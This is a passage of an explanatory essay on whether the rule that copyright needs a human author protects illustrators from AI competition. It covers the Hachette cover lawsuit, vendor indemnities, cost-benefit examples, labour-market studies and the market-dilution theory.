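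Robert Santora's lawsuit against the publisher Hachette tested part of this question. Santora, a freelance artist, had made covers for ten books by the thriller and romance novelist Sandra Brown. Hachette later reissued books with new covers, and Santora sued, claiming that these were unauthorised versions of his. *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations* (Weld, 2025) reported the suit on 20 June 2025. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) dates the filing two years earlier, which appears to be a mistake.

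The headlines overstated AI's role in the case. Plagiarism Today found only one reference to AI in the original complaint, where Santora alleged that Hachette had used "techniques such as artificial intelligence". He was suggesting one way Hachette might have copied him. Hachette denied it and said its own human designers had made the covers.

Santora's main difficulty was that copyright does not protect a general style. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI*, he pointed to features such as Brown's name in large sans-serif letters and a cleaner, more unified look. Nobody can own large letters or a modern look, but a particular combination of layout, colour, composition and type can be protected. Santora then had to show that Hachette had copied that combination and not just the conventions of romance covers.

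A federal judge in New York dismissed the artist's claims against Hachette in July 2026 because he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* suggests he may be able to try again, while Plagiarism Today mentions only a possible appeal. The dismissal does not establish that AI covers are legally safe, since the similarity test is the same whether a designer or a generator made the cover.

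A designer who uploads another artist's cover to a generator takes a further risk, because uploading it makes a copy. The artist might have a claim over that copy even if the generated cover looks quite different, although the designer could argue fair use.

The outcome is harder to predict when the designer uploads nothing but the model was trained on the artist's work. The lawsuit by Sarah Andersen and other artists against Stability AI and Midjourney may help to settle this, but PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the hearing on whether to decide the case without a trial has been moved to 29 September 2027. Until then, an illustrator who promises a client that an AI image infringes nobody's rights takes a risk they can't measure.

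### What the vendors' indemnities cover

Some image generator companies offer to take on part of that risk for paying business customers. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the company covers claims that a customer's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Adobe (2026) makes a similar promise for its Firefly generator. Google Cloud (2026) lists the services it covers and offers protection against claims over both the generated output and its own use of training data.

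| Company | Who gets an indemnity for images | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Nobody under its standard terms | The user must cover Midjourney's losses instead |
| OpenAI | Customers using its programming interface, or ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare | No cover for modified output, or for trademark claims over its use in trade |
| Adobe | Teams and large businesses on certain plans | US$10,000 for each output or claim |
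| Google Cloud | Cloud customers using listed services | In April 2026 the list included generally available versions of Imagen and Gemini |

OpenAI's indemnity therefore doesn't cover a freelance illustrator with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription or, apparently, a small firm on the ChatGPT Business plan. Both OpenAI and Adobe offer to pay for certain lawsuits, but they disclaim any general warranty that output is free of infringement.

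Adobe's $10,000 cap is low for a copyright case. It appears to include the cost of the defence, and if so, the documentary producer who spent more than $75,000 defending a fair use claim would have recovered less than a seventh of that. Adobe covers trademark, privacy and publicity claims as well as copyright, but it does not cover other companies' models that customers use inside its software.

A company that wants copyright in an AI-assisted picture has to change it or combine it with human-made material, but it can lose the indemnity by doing so. OpenAI withdraws cover if the customer has modified the output or combined it with other companies' products. Adobe's exclusion is narrower and applies only to claims that arise from the change or combination. If a customer adds a hand-drawn border to a Firefly picture and another artist sues over the original picture, the customer can argue that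 the border had nothing to do with the claim. A customer who did the same with an OpenAI picture might have no cover.

A customer who knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe can't rely on OpenAI's promise either. That probably excludes someone who asked for a famous character by name.

These indemnities cover claims by outsiders that the picture copied their work. They would not compensate the novelist's publisher for withdrawing a cover, or the hotel for a rival's posters of its picture. An illustrator who had falsely promised that the cover was human-made would also have to pay for that breach without an indemnity, because the client's complaint would be about the broken promise, not infringement.

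## Does the rule protect human artists from AI competition?

The human authorship requirement protects an artist's job only when the buyer needs to stop others from copying the picture and would otherwise have used AI. A publisher that prefers a particular illustrator's work will hire her regardless of the law, and a café that wants a free flyer won't hire anyone. Doctorow's claim in Pluralistic that employers will have to pay people if they want control applies to buyers who would use AI if they could copyright the result.

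Some buyers want exclusive rights and have to pay for them. ZURB, a design company that published a survey of illustrators, warns clients that full copyright is "a real cost" when their legal team asks for it. It is hard to say how many of these buyers would switch to AI if its pictures also came with copyright.

### When are exclusive rights worth paying for?

A buyer who cares only about money should hire a human when the expected loss from being copied is greater than the extra cost of human work. The loss should include only what copyright would have prevented, because trademark law may stop some copying anyway and some copiers are out of reach. The buyer should therefore hire a human if:

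*chance of copying × loss if copied × share of the loss that copyright would prevent > human fee − cost of the AI version*

The figures below are invented, and they assume that the human and AI versions are equally good.

| | Social-media image used for one week | Character meant for toys and clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human artist's fee | $250 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the AI version | $5 | $500 |
| Extra cost of human work | $245 | $7,500 |
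| Chance that a rival copies it | 5% | 30% |
| Loss if a rival copies it | $100 | $100,000 |
| Share of the loss that copyright would prevent | 50% | 60% |
| Expected loss that copyright would prevent | $2.50 | $18,000 |

The business should use AI for the social-media image. Even if a rival were certain to copy it, copyright would save the business only $50, about a fifth of the extra cost of hiring someone.

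The toy company should hire the artist unless the chance of copying is 12.5% or less. The character costs 32 times as much to draw as the social-media image, but copying it does 1,000 times as much damage because years of sales depend on the character.

The toy company would pay a human artist up to $18,500 before the AI version became the better deal. But the rule only gives it a reason to hire some human artist, so an illustrator who asks for more than $3,000 would still lose the job to one who offers an equally good design at that price.

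### Do enough buyers need exclusive rights?

Most commissioned pictures are probably more like the social-media image than the toy character, so their buyers have little reason to pay extra for copyright.

The best reply is that the jobs most likely to pass the test are among the larger ones, such as designing the lead character of a game or a film, so the rule could protect a good share of artists' income even if it protected few commissions. But it would give little help to artists who are starting out, who may depend on small jobs to build a portfolio.

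### What if the buyer hides its use of AI?

*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) quotes a creative worker who complained that image libraries contain "an abundance of AI artwork trying to pass as not-AI". A company can also pass off its own AI-made products as human work. Suppose the toy company uses AI, claims copyright anyway, and estimates a one-in-four chance that a copier could prove it used AI. Its expected loss from lacking copyright falls from $18,000 to $4,500. That is less than the $7,500 it saves by using AI, so it profits from the deception.

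But hiding AI use is riskier for a valuable character than for a minor picture. A rival sued over the character has a strong reason to demand the working files, and a film studio that wants to license it may ask for them too. In the example, disclosing AI use costs the company less than hiding it once the chance of exposure passes about 42%, even before counting legal fees or damage to its reputation.

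Better proof of how people made their pictures would therefore make the rule more useful to artists. Makridis (2026) makes the related argument in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that if audiences value human-made work, credible evidence of its origin becomes economically important.

### Is a little human work enough?

Doctorow argues that employers who plan to pay an artist for "final touches" would own only those touches. This argument works when the artist comes in at the end of the process, but a company can also bring the artist in at the beginning.

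The toy company could pay an artist $1,500 for one careful drawing of the character, then spend $500 generating the poses, colours and packaging. Anyone who copied the generated pictures would also be copying the drawing wherever it was still visible in them. The company would get much of the protection it wanted for $2,000 instead of $8,000. Filmmakers could save money in a similar way. The U.S. Copyright Office says that a film with AI-generated special effects or backgrounds can still have copyright as a whole, although those parts have no copyright of their own.

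The rule helps artists because the company still has to pay someone for the drawing that gives the character its look, and it loses protection wherever the generator departs from that drawing. But it no longer needs anyone to draw the other 50 pictures. The rule rewards human authorship, and a company can get that with much less human labour than drawing every picture would take.

### Do free images make the competition worse?

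The rule might make AI competition harsher, because anyone can share a picture that nobody owns for free. In a comment on the Copyright Office's inquiry, Dallas Joder warned that "a public domain flood" of cheap foreign AI content would sweep American artists away.

Copyright would not make AI pictures scarce, though. A customer asked to pay for one AI picture of a lighthouse could generate another for a few cents, so the copyright owner could rarely charge much more than that. The human artist loses the commission to cheap AI pictures whether or not those pictures are copyrighted.

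AI images that become famous are an exception, because buyers want that particular image and won't accept a substitute. If a popular character has no copyright, anyone can put it on T-shirts for free, and those shirts compete with ones that human artists designed. But copyright would give the character's maker a stronger reason to produce and promote more such characters. The Authors Guild feared this when it told the Copyright Office that equal protection would give producers of AI works "unfair leverage in the marketplace". On balance, artists are probably better off if AI images have no copyright.

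### How has AI affected freelancers and illustrators?

Most studies of freelance platforms use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much the amount of work changed in jobs that AI can do, then subtract the change over the same period in jobs that AI affects less. This helps separate the effect of AI from a general slump.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites Demirci and colleagues (2025), who found that job posts for image creation fell 17% because of generative AI. Posts for writing and coding work that AI could automate fell 21% compared with more manual jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 study of employment histories on Upwork, a large freelance platform. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers offering writing-related services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. Designers and image editors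 had similar losses after the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

However, a 2023 study by Jing Liu and colleagues, also using Upwork data, found no such fall in image work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) treats this contradiction as a sign that the effect is hard to measure in detail. Liu's team grouped jobs by skill tags and counted posts and clients, while the 2024 study followed individual freelancers. The image generators of 2022 and 2023 were much weaker than today's, so even the larger estimates may be out of date.

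Newer figures from Upwork look more encouraging. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher in AI-related postings than in others, after controlling for the type of work and the month. The researchers suggest that clients are paying for broader projects, but they work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from that explanation. The figure also covers all kinds of freelance work, and illustrators could still be losing commissions if the larger AI projects go to other people.

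Surveys of artists are gloomier:

- Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 verified professionals. Most strongly opposed using generative AI. They reported fewer job opportunities, more stress, and pressure to use AI from clients, bosses and peers.
- The UK-based Association of Photographers found that 58% of respondents had lost work to generative AI, as reported in PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). About 600 of its 3,000 members replied.
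- In ZURB's survey, around 60% of illustrators said AI had affected their work or income in the past year, and a third of those said "significantly". ZURB admits that it can't tell whether AI lowered rates or people blamed it for a poor year.
- The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes a worldwide survey of 1,500 illustrators, which found that income growth was declining. That can mean that incomes were still rising, only more slowly.

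The photographers' figure of 58% may overstate the losses, because it counts only the members who replied to the survey. If none of the others had lost work, the share would be about 12% of the membership. Respondents also reported a 10% rise in income over the year, so losing some commissions to AI did not necessarily leave them poorer.

Many artists compete with AI and use it at the same time. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of those 11 used AI tools, and seven said AI was replacing work. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer and video editor, said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most. The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are. Trademark law can protect a logo without a human author, so a business that wants a logo of its own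 has less reason to pay for human authorship than one that wants a picture book.

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that demand for dedicated creative roles had risen. It used two sets of US job advertisements, a survey of 1,433 creatives in the US and UK, and other research. Adobe sells AI tools to creatives, so it has an interest in the result. The finding may still be right, because companies can hire more designers as employees while commissioning fewer pictures from freelancers. Adobe also reported that creative work was moving from producing first versions towards selecting, directing and dealing with clients. This is consistent with the example of the toy company that buys one drawing and generates the rest.

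### How has AI affected image markets?

The strongest research design comes from a large stock-image marketplace. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) explains that in December 2022 the marketplace announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them, but it kept those images out of certain markets. Researchers could therefore compare markets that admitted AI images with markets on the same site that did not.

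*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), an earlier version of the research, found that AI images competed with other pictures and crowded out their production. Customers gained because the quality and variety of the pictures on offer increased, but contributors who didn't use AI had a harder time.

This happened although purely AI-generated images had no US copyright, so the rule did not keep AI out of the market. But the rule would probably help artists least in a stock library, because most customers there don't need exclusive rights. The finding is much weaker evidence about film or toy characters.

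*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* examined posts on Pixiv, a Japanese platform for anime- and manga-style art, before and after the launch of a prominent image generator. It focused on established artists who had not adopted AI as their main tool. After the launch, illustrators uploaded significantly less and their posts received less attention, measured by bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected, which the researchers attributed to the need for a consistent style across panels.

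### Can any study isolate the effect of the copyright rule?

None of these studies can separate the effect of the rule from that of cheap image generation. They compare periods before and after image generators arrived, or jobs and markets that were more and less exposed to them, but the US copyright rule was the same throughout. They can show how much work artists lost under the rule, but not how much more artists would have lost without it.

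Comparing the months before and after March 2026 would not show the rule's effect on artists either, because the Supreme Court's refusal did not change the law. The rule was also in place before image generators became widely available, so Americans have never been able to easily generate pictures and also expect copyright in them.

A sudden change in technology is easier to study. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses the unexpected leak of an image generator that made anime-style pictures cheaper to produce than other kinds. It compares the two kinds of picture on a Chinese platform where clients commission art. The leak did not change who owned the images, so the comparison is a good way to study cheap generation but not copyright.

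Upwork could test Doctorow's claim better with its existing data by comparing job posts that ask for full copyright with similar posts that don't. If the rule protects artists, image generators should have reduced the first group less. It would be hard to find posts that are otherwise alike. Comic artists on Pixiv held up better than illustrators, which the researchers attributed to a technical weakness of the generators. Publishers also want to own comics, so an Upwork study could easily mistake that sort of protection, which may disappear as generators improve, for the effect of copyright.

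### Should AI output have its own form of protection?

Congress could create a separate right for AI output with its own rules, which lawyers call a sui generis right. It created such rights for semiconductor chip designs in 1984 and boat hull designs in 1998. Supporters told the Copyright Office that a right for AI output could expire sooner than copyright and come with clear rules on who owns the output. The campaign group Public Knowledge suggested that registration could be faster and cheaper, with a record of which parts came from AI.

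Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub warned that works made with AI tools would be less commercially viable if people could not be sure of copyright protection. Others feared that AI development would move to countries with more generous laws, which is a version of the claim that the rule discourages AI creativity.

Perhaps the best argument for a separate, modest right for declared AI output is that it would give companies a reason to be honest. At present, a company loses protection if it admits using AI but may keep it by hiding that use. Disclosure would also make it easier for artists' customers to know what they were buying.

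In its January 2025 report, the Copyright Office rejected the idea for several reasons:

- **Incentives.** The constitutional purpose of copyright is to encourage human authors. AI developers already have patents, trade secrets, copyright in their software and the advantage of being first, and the technology has spread quickly without copyright in its output. The AI company Hugging Face told the Office that hopes of such copyright drive little or no innovation.
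- **Harm to human authors.** Extra protection could add to a flood of AI content that makes human work harder to find and to live on.
- **Other countries.** No clear gap in protection had yet emerged, and most countries that had considered the question also required a human author.
- **Certainty.** A new statute would not give much, because someone would still have to examine how each work came about.
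- **Disabled artists.** They can already get copyright when AI helps them to express their own ideas. The Office had registered a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke, in which AI turned another singer's performance into Travis's voice.

The first two reasons are in tension. If AI output needs no encouragement because it is already plentiful, extra protection might not increase it much. The Office can answer that people will build generators anyway, but would put more effort into marketing the output if they could own it. This is plausible, but the report has little evidence for it. Its clearest example of harm comes from music. Universal Music had complained that some 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute artists' royalties, which streaming services pay from a shared pool. Illustrators, however, usually earn a fee for each commission,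 so an extra AI picture reduces their income only if a client uses it instead of hiring them.

For artists, the effect of a new right would depend on how long it lasted. A right as long as copyright would remove the toy company's reason to hire a human, while a two-year right would remove only part of it. If the company expected its $18,000 loss to fall evenly over five years, $10,800 would still come after the right expired. That is more than the extra $7,500 that human work costs, so the company would still have a reason to hire a human. But a two-year right would fully cover most advertising images, whose owners have little need for it.

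The Office has the stronger argument for now, mainly because supporters of protection have not shown that people are abandoning valuable projects without it. A short-term right that required disclosure of AI use would harm artists much less than full copyright, and Congress could reasonably consider it if hidden AI use became a serious problem.

### Market dilution

Rights holders suing AI companies are relying on a theory called market dilution. When courts decide whether copying is fair use, they consider, among other things, how it affects the market for the original. Traditionally, that has meant asking whether people would buy the copy instead. Under the dilution theory, training an AI system on books can harm authors' markets because the system produces huge numbers of competing books, even if none of them copies protected expression.

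The Copyright Office endorsed the theory in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on AI training. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* criticises the Office for adopting a new and untested theory. The theory is new and untested, but so is any first legal response to a technology that can produce a novel in minutes.

A court first set out the theory the next month, in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Judge Vince Chhabria warned that AI could "flood the market", according to the business news site PYMNTS. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the authors suing Meta had offered no evidence of dilution. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) points out that his remarks were dicta, so they were not needed to decide the case and do not bind other judges. Judge William Alsup had already dismissed a similar worry in the Anthropic case, comparing it to a complaint that schoolchildren who learn to write well will compete with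 existing authors.

The biggest test so far is the combined lawsuit by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) counts 56 briefs from outside groups, with 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither. At least 44 discussed dilution. The Association of American Publishers said that its members risked losing sales and visibility to AI books "built on the backs of their own works". Authors Alliance, which published Kang's article, called this "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that *Bridgerton*'s author can't use copyright to keep rival romance novels off the market.

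Copyright has never protected authors from competitors who write something new. But AI companies, unlike most such competitors, copied millions of books first, and the question in court is whether that copying was fair. The answer may depend on proof that AI books reduce sales. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, published by the defendant, OpenAI, says the plaintiffs withdrew one of their key studies in October 2026 after the court granted a motion from OpenAI. The company had complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers funded the study without saying so. It is unclear whether the study concerned dilution.

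Rights holders won an important appeal on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), which opposes the dilution theory, calls this the first federal appeal ruling on AI training. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues that the ruling is bad news for generative AI companies. But according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI.

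The dilution theory therefore remained unsettled in early December 2026, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on it. If the New York plaintiffs win, AI developers may have to pay for training material, and artists who sue over pictures could use the same argument. Artists might then earn licence fees, but they would not necessarily regain their small commissions. The business would have a financial reason to hire the human artist only if the $5 social-media image cost over $240 more.
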